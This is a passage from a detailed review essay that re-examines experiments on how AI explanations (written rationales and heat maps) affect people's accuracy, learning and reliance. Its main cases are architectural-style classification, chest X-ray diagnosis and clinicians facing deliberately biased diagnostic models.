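While the AI was helping, people shown incorrect explanations were less accurate than people shown correct ones (p = .021). Spitzer and colleagues describe this as part of a "misinformation effect", psychologists' term for how false information about an event can distort someone's memory of it. But people shown incorrect explanations were almost as accurate as those who saw only the AI's label (p = .293).

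An incorrect explanation can lower accuracy in two ways. It takes the place of a correct explanation that would have helped, and it may also confuse people who would have done well with the label alone. The gap of 6.5 percentage points between correct and incorrect explanations combines both effects. Accuracy was about 4.6 points higher with a correct explanation than with the label alone, and only 1.9 points lower with an incorrect one, which is less than a quarter of one answer over twelve buildings.

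The distinction matters when deciding whether to show explanations. A system that sometimes gives incorrect explanations is no worse than one that shows labels alone if those explanations only fail to help, but if they do harm, the decision depends on how common they are. If the figures are taken at face value, explanations for right labels would raise accuracy overall as long as more than about 29% of them were correct.

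Those figures are too imprecise to settle the matter. A 95% interval calculated from the published test statistic puts performance with incorrect explanations between about 9 points worse and 5 points better than with the bare label. The experiment found no clear added harm, but it can't rule out a harm larger than the estimated gap between correct and incorrect explanations. Spitzer and colleagues also don't report a direct test of whether participants did better with correct explanations than with the bare label while the AI was helping them.

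The incorrect explanations seemed to make the task more demanding. People who saw them rated their workload at 33.6%, compared with 28.3% for those with correct explanations and 28.8% for those with labels only. They may have noticed that the explanation didn't fit the label and had to work out which to believe. The descriptions of the styles would usually have supported the label, which could be why these participants still followed 86% of the labels.

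### Working without the AI afterwards

In the final test, people who had seen incorrect explanations scored 63.3%, compared with 72.5% for those who had seen correct ones. In the preprint, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) called this difference significant at p = .085 and concluded that incorrect explanations impair people's ability to do the task on their own. The published version reports the same figures but concludes that the data do not support that hypothesis. Its abstract still refers to impaired "procedural knowledge" (the ability to do the task). Baer and colleagues cite the experiment as finding that incorrect explanations impair later independent work.

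Even p = .085 may be too low. It comes from doubling a one-sided p-value of .043 to correct for multiple tests. But Spitzer and colleagues compare the incorrect-explanation group with three others, and the correction they name would triple the smallest of three p-values, as they did when analysing participants' accounts of the styles. Tripling .043 would give about .13. The same change would raise the p-value for accuracy during the AI's help from .021 to about .03, which would still be significant.

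A more serious problem is that the group with correct explanations was ahead before anyone saw an explanation. It led the incorrect-explanation group by 6.7 points in the first test and by 9.2 points in the last. Its lead over the label-only group was 7.1 points in both tests. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups at the start, but a chance difference can still carry over into later scores.

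The groups with AI help improved by nearly the same amount from the first test to the last. The label-only group improved by 13.8 points, the correct-explanation group by 13.7 and the incorrect-explanation group by 11.2, while the group without AI fell by 2.9. The 2.5-point difference between the correct- and incorrect-explanation groups equals 0.15 of a building per person and was not statistically significant (p = .971). Subtracting the first score probably overcorrects, because scores on a six-building test depend partly on luck, so the best estimate of the effect is between 2.5 and 9.2 points.

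Spitzer and colleagues also emphasise that accuracy fell most after the AI's removal in the group with incorrect explanations. In their statistical model, accuracy fell 13.1 points more in that group than in the no-AI group, and 12.9 points more in the label-only group than in the no-AI group. The difference between the two is far too small to mean anything. The fall is also a poor measure of lost knowledge, because participants had been copying labels that were always right and their accuracy was bound to drop without them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), another experiment with logic puzzles, likewise found that people's performance with AI overstated how well they would do without it.

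A bare label taught people as much as a label with a correct explanation. Each of the twelve correctly labelled photographs was a worked example that participants could compare with the style descriptions. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, found something similar among medical novices learning to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans at a Chinese teaching hospital. Some trained with an AI that marked the suspicious spot and estimated the probability of cancer, but didn't list the features behind the estimate. They later diagnosed 82.4% of new cases correctly without help, compared with 77.8% for novices who had trained without AI.

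This suggests that incorrect explanations did so little damage to later accuracy because people could still learn from the correct labels. The group with incorrect explanations improved by 14.2 points relative to the group without AI, although that difference was also not statistically significant (p = .061).

### Participants' own accounts of the styles

The strongest evidence of added harm comes from the descriptions of the styles that participants wrote at the end. A language model graded each one from 0 to 5 against the descriptions shown at the start, and its grades agreed reasonably well with those of two human coders. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only labels (p = .046). The label-only group had no explanations to benefit from, so a lost benefit can't explain the difference.

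The comparison with correct explanations shows a difference in the same direction, but it is less certain (54.6% against 60.0%, p = .104). The score was also 2.6 points lower than in the group without AI, but that difference could easily be chance (p = .241). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that participants made the right decisions for the wrong reasons. That is plausible, since someone who repeatedly reads Art Deco features under an Art Nouveau label could confuse the descriptions of the two styles while still recognising many of the buildings.

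Other research suggests that people can perform a task without being able to describe how they do it. In the line-graph experiment by Baer and colleagues, some participants predicted the simulated classifier's answers well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. Even with perfect heat maps, only 14 of 51 people named the right pattern. A test of accuracy alone could therefore miss a mistaken belief, which might matter if the person later has to justify a decision or teach someone else.

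But the scores may partly measure how well people remembered the introductory text. One participant who scored 4.33 out of 5 closely followed its wording, including the iron, glass and ceramics of Art Nouveau. People who saw only labels had more reason to reopen the descriptions, because they had no other account of the styles to read. If they did so more often, they would have scored higher even if the incorrect explanations had created no false beliefs. Comparing how often each group opened the descriptions would help separate these possibilities.

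The difference also looks less secure in a regression that controls for workload, trust and attitudes to AI. None of the three kinds of AI help significantly affected scores on the accounts relative to no AI, and the model explained only 6.6% of the variation in those scores. The accounts are a reason to take the misinformation effect seriously, but they are one result from 40 people per group, tested a few minutes after reading the explanations.

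Trust ratings for correct and incorrect explanations differed by only 1.7 points. Spitzer and colleagues infer that explanations raise trust whether or not they are correct, but all four groups' ratings fell within about four points of each other, and the group without AI gave a rating of 46.3% to a system it had never used. The questionnaire may mostly have measured people's general attitudes to AI. Higher trust was associated with slightly lower accuracy while participants had the AI's help (p = .078), which is strange because the AI's answers were always correct.

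### What an always-correct model can reveal

Spitzer and colleagues kept every label correct so that differences between the groups would reflect the explanations and not wrong labels. This isolates how incorrect explanations affect whether participants accept correct labels. It also makes the learning results easier to interpret, because participants never practised on a wrong label.

However, when every label is right, accuracy is the share of labels that people follow, so every mistake is an under-reliance error and over-reliance can't occur. A participant who copied each label without looking at the building would have scored 100%. In the preprint, Spitzer and colleagues mistook the larger number of overrides in the incorrect-explanation group for over-reliance. That remark does not appear in the published version.

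The higher accuracy with correct explanations may therefore reflect persuasion more than understanding. Participants who saw them accepted more labels, but they did not improve more than the label-only group on the unaided tests or describe the styles any better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that people accept right advice more often when it comes with explanations, but warns against taking this as evidence that they can tell right advice from wrong.

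In the second lung cancer experiment, novices with full AI assistance disagreed with 76% of the AI's wrong classifications and 14% of its right ones. If the AI had always been right, He and colleagues could have measured only the 14%, and would not have known whether the novices were judging the scans or simply agreeing. The AI in the building experiment was always right, so that experiment could not detect whether incorrect explanations help by warning people that the AI may be wrong, as mismatched bird pictures may have done for experts.

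People in the incorrect-explanation group also saw twelve incorrect explanations in a row. Anyone who noticed the pattern could have stopped reading them, which would have limited the damage. In ordinary use, where most explanations might be sound, readers would have less reason to watch for the occasional bad one. Spitzer and colleagues recommend testing different mixtures of correct and incorrect explanations, and suggest that longer exposure could entrench misunderstandings that barely begin to form in a 15-minute session.

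## Doctors reading chest X-rays with explanations of varying quality

Unlike the building experiment, the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues included both right and wrong labels, and participants judged some cases without an explanation. Each X-ray also appeared equally often in every condition, so any difference in accuracy between heat maps and written explanations can't be due to one condition having harder images, which was a weakness of the bird experiment.

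### Eighty X-rays in four blocks

The 85 participants ranged from medical students to trainee radiologists, and most came from the United Kingdom and Romania. All had passed a screening that included a quiz on three X-rays. Kayser and colleagues deliberately excluded specialist radiologists because decision-support tools are generally thought most useful to clinicians who have some training in a task but aren't experts in it.

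Each participant judged 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. One block showed only the model's label, and the others added a heat map, a written explanation or both. For each case, participants saw the X-ray, some background on the patient and a single finding suggested by the model, such as pneumonia. They rated the finding "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The researchers shuffled the order of the blocks. One classifier produced all the labels, but the researchers told participants that each block used a different AI. They chose cases so that 70% of the labels were right, or about 14 per block. The best-performing fifth of participants earned double pay.

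Three radiologists had judged the labels beforehand, and a label counted as right if at least two of them thought the finding was definitely or maybe present. The researchers dropped any X-ray on which one radiologist answered "definitely present" and another "not present", but agreement on the remaining 80 was only moderate. Pairs of radiologists had kappa scores between 0.45 and 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the participants' errors may therefore have been defensible readings.

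The model only suggested that a finding was present, so a wrong label was a false alarm, and a participant who rejected a correct label missed a real finding. The experiment provides no evidence about how explanations affect doctors when a model misses a disease.

### Revealing, confusing, misleading and convincing explanations

The radiologists rated how correctly an explanation accounted for the finding when the label was right, and how correctly it pointed out features that would be relevant to the suggested finding when the label was wrong. An explanation of a wrong label could therefore earn a high rating, for example by pointing out a real shadow that is typical of pneumonia in a patient who doesn't have pneumonia.

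Kayser and colleagues split the ratings at the median and treated the upper half as correct. They illustrate each resulting combination with one X-ray.

| Combination | Label | Explanation rating | Finding the model suggested | Effect on participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Low | Atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) | More accurate than with the label alone |
| Confusing | Right | Low | Aspiration | Less accurate than with the label alone |
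| Misleading | Wrong | High | Alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs) | Drawn towards agreeing with the wrong label |
| Convincing | Right | High | Pneumonia | Highly accurate, especially with written explanations |

In the revealing and convincing cases, the quality of the explanation matches that of the label. Kayser and colleagues call these explanations "insightful" and the mismatched ones "deceptive".

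Because the researchers split the explanations at the median rating, "incorrect" means only that an explanation was rated in the lower half. It may still have contained a good deal of correct information, and two explanations with nearly the same rating could fall on opposite sides of the line. But the general pattern doesn't depend on the split, because their statistical model used the full range of ratings. As ratings rose, participants became more accurate when the AI's label was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Both trends were weaker for written explanations than for heat maps or the combination of the two.

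The ratings don't measure faithfulness, so a poorly rated heat map could still show accurately where the network looked.

### Written explanations made participants more agreeable

Averaged over all 80 cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated right labels from wrong ones. On wrong labels, participants with written explanations alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with both written explanations and heat maps, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with heat maps alone. In the misleading cases, written explanations made participants 10.1 points more likely to agree with the model than no explanation did.

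The same readiness to agree helped when the model's label was right but its explanation was poor. In those cases, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with written explanations than with heat maps, and 5.7 points more accurate than with the two combined. Overall, they agreed with the model 67.3% of the time when it gave written explanations and 63.8% of the time with the other types.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when the extra agreement improves overall accuracy. Written explanations lowered accuracy on wrong labels by an average of about 6.8 points compared with the other two types. For total agreement to be 3.5 points higher, they must have raised accuracy on right labels by about 2 points. With 70% of labels right, the gain and the loss nearly cancel, which fits the lack of an overall difference. They would balance if about 76% of labels were right. If 90% were right,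 overall accuracy would be about one point higher with written explanations. The estimate assumes that participants would behave the same way with a better model, and it treats false alarms and missed findings as equally bad.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested a model that was right more often. In their study, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All of them saw a score from the model, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. The radiologists with heat maps followed 82.1% of the model's correct labels, compared with 72.4% for those without. But they overruled only 50.8% of its wrong labels, compared with 57.7% for those without.

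So heat maps, too, can make doctors more likely to agree with a model. Judging by the published accuracy figures, the model was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, so agreeing with it more often improved accuracy. The radiologists' plain accuracy works out at about 79% with heat maps and 71% without. Senoner and colleagues report a gain of 4.7 percentage points in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to X-rays with and without lesions. The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, since both groups found 90.4% of the lesions. The drop in overruling the model when it was wrong is much less certain, because it rests on only five X-rays. Senoner and colleagues also did not rate the heat maps for correctness, so the average gain could hide a loss of accuracy on X-rays with poor heat maps.

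Kayser and colleagues suggest that doctors agree with written explanations because they sound assertive or human. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the wording. The text generator was trained on real radiology reports, so it expressed about as much certainty as radiologists ordinarily do. Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians' RAIR was 77% for advice with a supporting citation and 34% for advice without one. Their RSR was 35% with a citation and 92% without.

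### Gains from matched explanations and losses from mismatched ones

Compared with the label alone, mismatched heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points (p < .05). Mismatched combinations of heat map and text lowered it by 3.9 points, a borderline result (p = .06). Matched combinations raised accuracy by 4.3 points (p < .005). Matched written explanations alone did slightly worse than no explanation.

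Kayser and colleagues give the gain from matched combinations over no explanation as 4.3 points in one paragraph and 6.3 in the next. Matched combinations beat matched heat maps by 4.5 points, so matched heat maps alone either didn't help participants (if the gain was 4.3) or helped by about 1.8 points (if it was 6.3). Either way, participants lost more from a mismatched heat map than they gained from a matched one.

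A hospital can't display only the matched explanations, because it would have to know which labels were wrong, and then it could just correct them. Whether showing explanations helps therefore depends on how often they match their labels. Based on the lower figure for the gain, a heat map with text would improve accuracy overall if more than about 48% of the explanations matched.

This may help explain why the results of medical experiments on explanations vary so much. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of such experiments, includes 13 that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. An experiment could easily show a benefit if most of its explanations were matched, and no benefit if many were mismatched.

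The reason the combination worked better than either part is less clear. Kayser and colleagues think participants used both the heat map and the text to judge whether the model was right. Contradictions between the two may have helped. If the text describes a shadow in the right lung and the heat map highlights the left, a reader can see that something is wrong without being able to settle the diagnosis. But the researchers did not measure how often the two disagreed, so this is a guess.

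### Liking an explanation and being helped by it

After the last block, participants ranked the four supposed AIs. On average, they ranked the one with written explanations highest and the one with heat maps lowest, below even the one that gave only a label.

| Condition | Average rank | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% |
| Both | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% |
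| Label only | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% |
| Heat map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% |

Participants also thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate. Explanations with text scored highest on all five qualities in the questionnaire, including trust, transparency and whether participants had learned something. Yet participants were most likely to be misled by wrong labels when they came with written explanations. A hospital that chose a system based on its doctors' preferences might well choose the one that made them worst at catching false alarms.

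The radiologists who checked the explanations generally rated the heat maps higher than the text. The two sets of ratings aren't strictly comparable, because a sentence about a shadow's location, size and severity contains more that a radiologist could fault than a coloured patch does. Still, lower correctness doesn't explain the participants' dislike of heat maps.

Participants also rated how useful each explanation had been in judging the label. They gave higher ratings when they agreed with the model, and this difference was larger when the explanation included text. The ratings therefore partly reflected whether an explanation supported the participant's decision. But ratings were also higher when participants' own answers were correct, and this link was about equally strong for every type of explanation.

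When participants correctly rejected a wrong label, they rated the heat map as more useful the less correct it was. They seem to have taken a poor heat map as a sign that the model was wrong. Their ratings of written explanations, and of the two combined, did not follow this pattern. As with the sentences about birds, mistakes may be harder to notice in a fluent written explanation of an X-ray than in a heat map.

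The correctness of an explanation had no significant effect on how long participants took per case. They took about 36 seconds with the label alone, 40 with a heat map and 43 with a written explanation or both. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) reports that a newer model's full written reasoning made expert radiologists more confident and let them finalise reports faster, but neither result shows that the reports were more accurate.

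Participants in the X-ray experiment liked written explanations and also agreed with them more, though how much they liked the explanations did not match how much they benefited from them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a different gap, between stated trust and reliance, among clinicians who say they are sceptical of AI advice but follow it anyway.

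A smaller survey found similar preferences but a different pattern of errors. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians and medical students to assess eight kinds of explanation and a label with no explanation. These participants also disliked heat maps, rating them 2.73 out of 5 for understandability, compared with 3.24 for no explanation. They preferred a box around the affected area with a written report, which scored 4.18. About half of them trusted the model's false diagnoses, and heat maps led to the most false diagnoses of any method.

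That last result conflicts with the finding that heat maps protect doctors better than text. But Wagner and Schlippe used only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis for each method, so a single difficult X-ray could explain the result. They also did not rate how correct the explanations were. One of their sample reports describes a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) when the label was atelectasis, so some explanations may not have matched their labels. Kayser and colleagues' comparison is stronger because it used the same X-rays for every type of explanation.

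### Why doubting a label after a bad explanation can be reasonable

As in the puzzle experiment, participants who rejected a right label because of a poor explanation may have had good reason to doubt it, because Kayser and colleagues found that explanations of wrong labels contained much less correct information than explanations of right ones.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much doubt a bad explanation justifies. Suppose a tool gives the right label for 80% of X-rays, and that bad explanations accompany 20% of its right labels and 60% of its wrong ones. Among 1,000 X-rays, 800 labels are right, and 160 of those have bad explanations. The other 200 labels are wrong, and 120 of those have bad explanations. The chance that a label with a bad explanation is right is therefore

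160 ÷ (160 + 120) = 57%

Among labels with good explanations, 640 are right and 80 are wrong, so 89% are right. A reviewer should be 80% confident in a label before looking at its explanation, 89% confident after seeing a good explanation, and 57% confident after seeing a bad one.

A bad explanation is reason to doubt a label, but not to reject it automatically. Someone who rejected all 280 labels with bad explanations would catch 120 errors but also discard 160 correct labels. If the tool were right only 70% of the time, as in the X-ray experiment, and bad explanations were distributed in the same way, a label with a bad explanation would be right 44% of the time, and rejecting it would be the better choice.

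Reviewers also have their own reading of the X-ray. Suppose that reading is correct 75% of the time, whether the label is right or wrong, and that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the quality of the explanation. For the tool that is right 80% of the time, the chance that the label is right is then:

| | Reviewer's own reading supports the label | Reviewer's own reading contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
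| **Good explanation** | 96% | 73% |
| **Bad explanation** | 80% | 31% |

The explanation changes the best decision only in the right-hand column. A reviewer who disagrees with the model should accept its label if the explanation is good and keep their own if it is bad. This policy produces errors in exactly the cases that Kayser and colleagues call confusing and misleading, but it does more good than harm if bad explanations are more common beside wrong labels than beside right ones. If they were equally common beside both, the quality of an explanation would not help reviewers judge the label, and they would do best to ignore it.

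In this example, 760 of the 1,000 explanations match their labels. If participants responded as they did to heat maps combined with text, gaining 4.3 points of accuracy from matched explanations and losing 3.9 from mismatched ones, showing explanations would raise accuracy by about 2.3 points. The rates of bad explanations are invented, so this figure is only an illustration.

The example also assumes that reviewers can recognise a bad explanation. The radiologists who rated the explanations had judged the labels too, and a participant who could rate explanations as well as they did might not need the model. Reviewers and models probably make related mistakes. A blurred or unusual X-ray could lead to a wrong label, a poor explanation and a wrong reading by the doctor, which would make the reviewer's disagreement weaker evidence than the table implies.

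### Small effects and an older model

The differences in the X-ray experiment are modest. Each block had about six wrong labels, so the 7.3-point gap between written explanations and the combination is less than half a decision per participant. The 85 participants made roughly 510 judgments of wrong labels in each condition. Treating those judgments as independent gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 13 points for the gap.

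The wrong labels also came from only 24 X-rays, divided between the revealing and misleading combinations. In the researchers' model, accuracy varied far more between X-rays than between participants (a variance of 0.295 against 0.059). A different set of 24 X-rays could therefore have given noticeably different results, even with more participants.

Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons, so a few were likely to look significant by chance. They registered their plan for the experiment in advance, and in an appendix they repeat the analysis with a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Some effects were then no longer significant. The gain from matched combinations still was, which makes it the most secure finding. The losses on wrong labels with written explanations and the harm from mismatched heat maps deserve less confidence, because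 they passed only the .05 threshold even before the correction.

The model is old by current standards. It paired a standard image network with a text generator, and scored 0.75 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The researchers wanted a realistic but imperfect system.

Newer models still make factual errors in their reasoning about X-rays. In *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists rated reasoning about 300 chest X-rays without knowing its source. On a five-point scale for factual accuracy, GPT 5.2 scored 4.19, MedGemma 1.5 scored 4.12 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.83, while human readers scored 4.88. GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also worse at describing locations on X-rays that showed disease than on normal ones, and a doctor checking a diagnosis needs the location most when disease is present.

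A better model would give doctors fewer wrong labels to catch, but its remaining errors might not be easier to spot. If its explanations improved equally for right and wrong labels, bad explanations would become rarer without becoming a stronger sign that a label is wrong, and a larger share of the wrong labels would come with misleadingly good explanations. Sharma and colleagues rated the quality of the reasoning but did not test how it affected doctors' decisions, so their results can't show whether the newer models have this problem.

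## Whether heat maps reveal a model that uses the wrong evidence

Heat maps might help reviewers catch a model that relies on the wrong evidence. If a model uses the collarbones to detect pneumonia, a faithful heat map will colour the collarbones, and a doctor, knowing that pneumonia affects the lungs, should see that something is wrong. US Food and Drug Administration guidance calls on developers to make a medical model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review its reasoning, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

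### Hospital clinicians and deliberately biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Their online survey described nine patients with acute respiratory failure and included each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For every patient, clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways) was a cause.

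Clinicians saw the first two cases without AI, to set a baseline. In the next six, they also saw a model's estimate for each diagnosis. Three of these cases used a standard model and three a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the estimates, while the other 231 saw only the estimates.

The trial's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biases, of which each clinician saw only one. One model always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. Another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Each model gave standard estimates for the other two diagnoses.

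The researchers created the biased pneumonia model by training a network to predict age and presenting it as a pneumonia detector. In a sample that the University of Michigan published, the network's heat map highlights bones outside the lungs, because bone density is a clue to age. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it. For a patient who did have pneumonia, the standard model's map highlights a clinically relevant part of the lung. Jabbour told the trade publication The Hospitalist that the team thought the bias was obvious from the maps and had expected participants to stop relying on the model.

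| Condition | Accuracy | Change from baseline in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% (68.3 to 77.8) | |
| Standard model, no heat map | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model, heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, no heat map | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model, heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heat maps may still have helped, and at the upper end of the interval they would have removed nearly two-thirds of the harm. But the interval excludes the roughly 11 points that clinicians would have recovered if they had recognised every biased model and relied on their own judgment.

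Clinicians using the standard model were also about 1.5 points more accurate when they saw heat maps. The gain with the biased models was less than one point larger, but it should have been much larger if clinicians had used the maps mainly to catch faulty models.

The Hospitalist reports that the harm came mainly from a loss of specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have. This follows from the trial's design, since every biased model over-diagnosed. A biased model can also miss disease. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gives the example of a model that rates women as lower risk for heart failure because it learned from records in which women are underdiagnosed. The trial offers little evidence about whether a heat map would expose that kind of bias.

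Clinicians could have missed the fault for several reasons. They may not have looked at the heat map, known how to read it, or known that a model can be biased. Or they may have seen which region the map marked without learning what the model had used in that region. Diagnostic accuracy, the trial's main outcome, doesn't show which of these reasons applied, but other experiments can test some of them.

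### Judging a model by its labels

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's labels and heat maps. They rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

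One model was sound, and another had learned to rely on irrelevant cues in its training pictures. In three other conditions, the model gave wrong labels because the researchers had trained it on mislabelled pictures, reset part of its network, or shown it breeds it had never learned. Participants rejected the model in these three conditions, mostly because of its labels and seldom because of the heat maps.

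The results were less clear for the model with irrelevant cues. Its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for three ways of computing heat maps, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model. Most participants noted that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from heat maps. This seems too strong for the irrelevant-cue model, because most participants noticed the problem and two of the three medians were two points lower than for the sound model. However, the researchers did not compare the heat maps with labels alone, so the labels may account for some of the difference.

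People who judge a model by its labels will have most trouble with one that gives right labels for bad reasons, but they will also have trouble when they can't tell whether a label is right. The participants could probably recognise many of the dogs, which Adebayo and colleagues suggest may be why they relied so heavily on the labels. Clinicians diagnosing respiratory failure were wrong about a quarter of the time on their own, so a biased model's mistakes would not have been obvious to them.

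### Looking at an explanation and learning from it

Eye tracking can test whether reviewers look at explanations. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, recorded the gaze of 19 intensive-care doctors as they treated a mannequin with sepsis in a simulated ward. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a fictional AI's recommendation, accompanied by four explanations, and could change the doses. Some recommendations were unsafe.

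The doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe (p = 0.002). Nearly all of the difference came from the recommendation itself. They fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, but Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few doctors to tell whether this difference was real. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which also describes an intensive-care simulation, likewise reports that unsafe advice drew more attention but its explanations did not.

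The doctors looked at the explanations between 3.3 and 6.1 times as much as their size on the screen would predict, but apparently didn't turn to them for help when the advice looked dangerous. Relative to size, they looked most at the explanation they rated least useful, a set of similar training examples that scored 1.4 out of 4. The experiment doesn't rule out that busy clinicians ignore heat maps, because none of the explanations was a heat map and doctors wearing eye-tracking glasses may look around more carefully than usual.

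People can learn from a heat map. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Participants studied pictures with the classifier's labels, and some also saw heat maps. They then predicted its labels for new pictures without maps, which required working out its rule.

Over three rounds, people who had seen only labels predicted correctly 56% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who had seen Grad-CAM heat maps scored 78% to 86%. Another group saw maps of the visually striking parts of each picture, computed without using the classifier, and did no better than the labels-only group. The benefit therefore came from what the Grad-CAM maps showed about the classifier, not from the colours on the picture.

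This is good evidence that lay people can read heat maps. But their task was far easier than the clinicians'. Participants knew they were supposed to work out how the classifier behaved, and telling a wolf from the snow behind it takes no expertise. The clinicians had patients to diagnose and saw the biased model's predictions for only three of them.

### Warning people about irrelevant cues

In the respiratory trial, 66.7% of the clinicians did not know that AI could be systematically biased according to patients' demographics, according to *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. This figure alone can't show that they would have made fewer mistakes if they had known.

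Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the idea directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They randomly chose which of their 200 participants to warn that a dog-breed classifier might rely on irrelevant cues. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend the classifier for use, again from 1 to 5.

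Some participants saw heat maps and others saw no explanation. A third condition used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a model's answers depend on a concept someone has named, such as stripes. A fourth showed the training images that had most influenced the model's answer. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
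|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Even without a warning, people who saw heat maps rated the faulty model lower than people who saw no explanation. However, their median rating was still in the middle of the scale, and a warning did not lower it. Adebayo and colleagues report that participants rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and the named concepts.

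With named concepts, the warning lowered the median rating for the faulty model from 3 to 2, but it also lowered the median for the sound model from 4 to 3, so the gap between them stayed the same. The warning may have made people stricter without making them better at telling the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, but the results give little support to the view that ignorance of bias is the main obstacle to spotting a faulty model, at least for heat maps.

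### Seeing the region but not the cue

A heat map shows which part of a picture a network used, but not which property of that part. If a map covers a dog's body, the network may have used the body's shape, its colour or the texture of its coat. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, created two species of artificial animal that differed in the position of their legs. They also made colour and the shape of the body's blocks correlate with the species. Colour and block shape occupy the same part of the picture, so a heat map could not show which of them the network used.

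Sixt and colleagues tested explanations other than heat maps by asking 240 people which attributes mattered to a model. One group saw a plain grid of pictures, sorted by how confident the model was in each species. A second group saw pictures altered step by step until the model changed its answer. A third saw sets of pictures that shared a feature an algorithm had found inside the network. People who saw the grid answered more accurately than those who saw the sets, and about as accurately overall as those who saw the altered pictures, though the altered pictures led to more accurate answers about some attributes.

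The success of the plain grid suggests that people could also catch the biased models in the respiratory trial by looking at many of their estimates together. Anyone who compared a few dozen of the pneumonia model's estimates with the patients' ages would find that it gave every patient over 80 a high likelihood. A hospital could make this comparison when testing the model before use, though a clinician with only three cases could not. Sixt and colleagues note that Twitter users discovered that the site's image-cropping algorithm favored white faces by inspecting its results, without any explanation of how it worked.

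Some cues don't have a region of their own. In the technical part of their 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They confirmed the reliance with a "spurious score":

spurious score = images that switch to the linked category when the cue is added ÷ images that the model had put in other categories

A model counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85. Heat maps marked the tag and the stripes reasonably well, but they did not reliably show that a model relied on the blur. The filter behind the COPD bias probably posed a similar problem because it affects the whole image. A heat map might highlight odd places, but it couldn't show a clinician that the model was responding to a filter.

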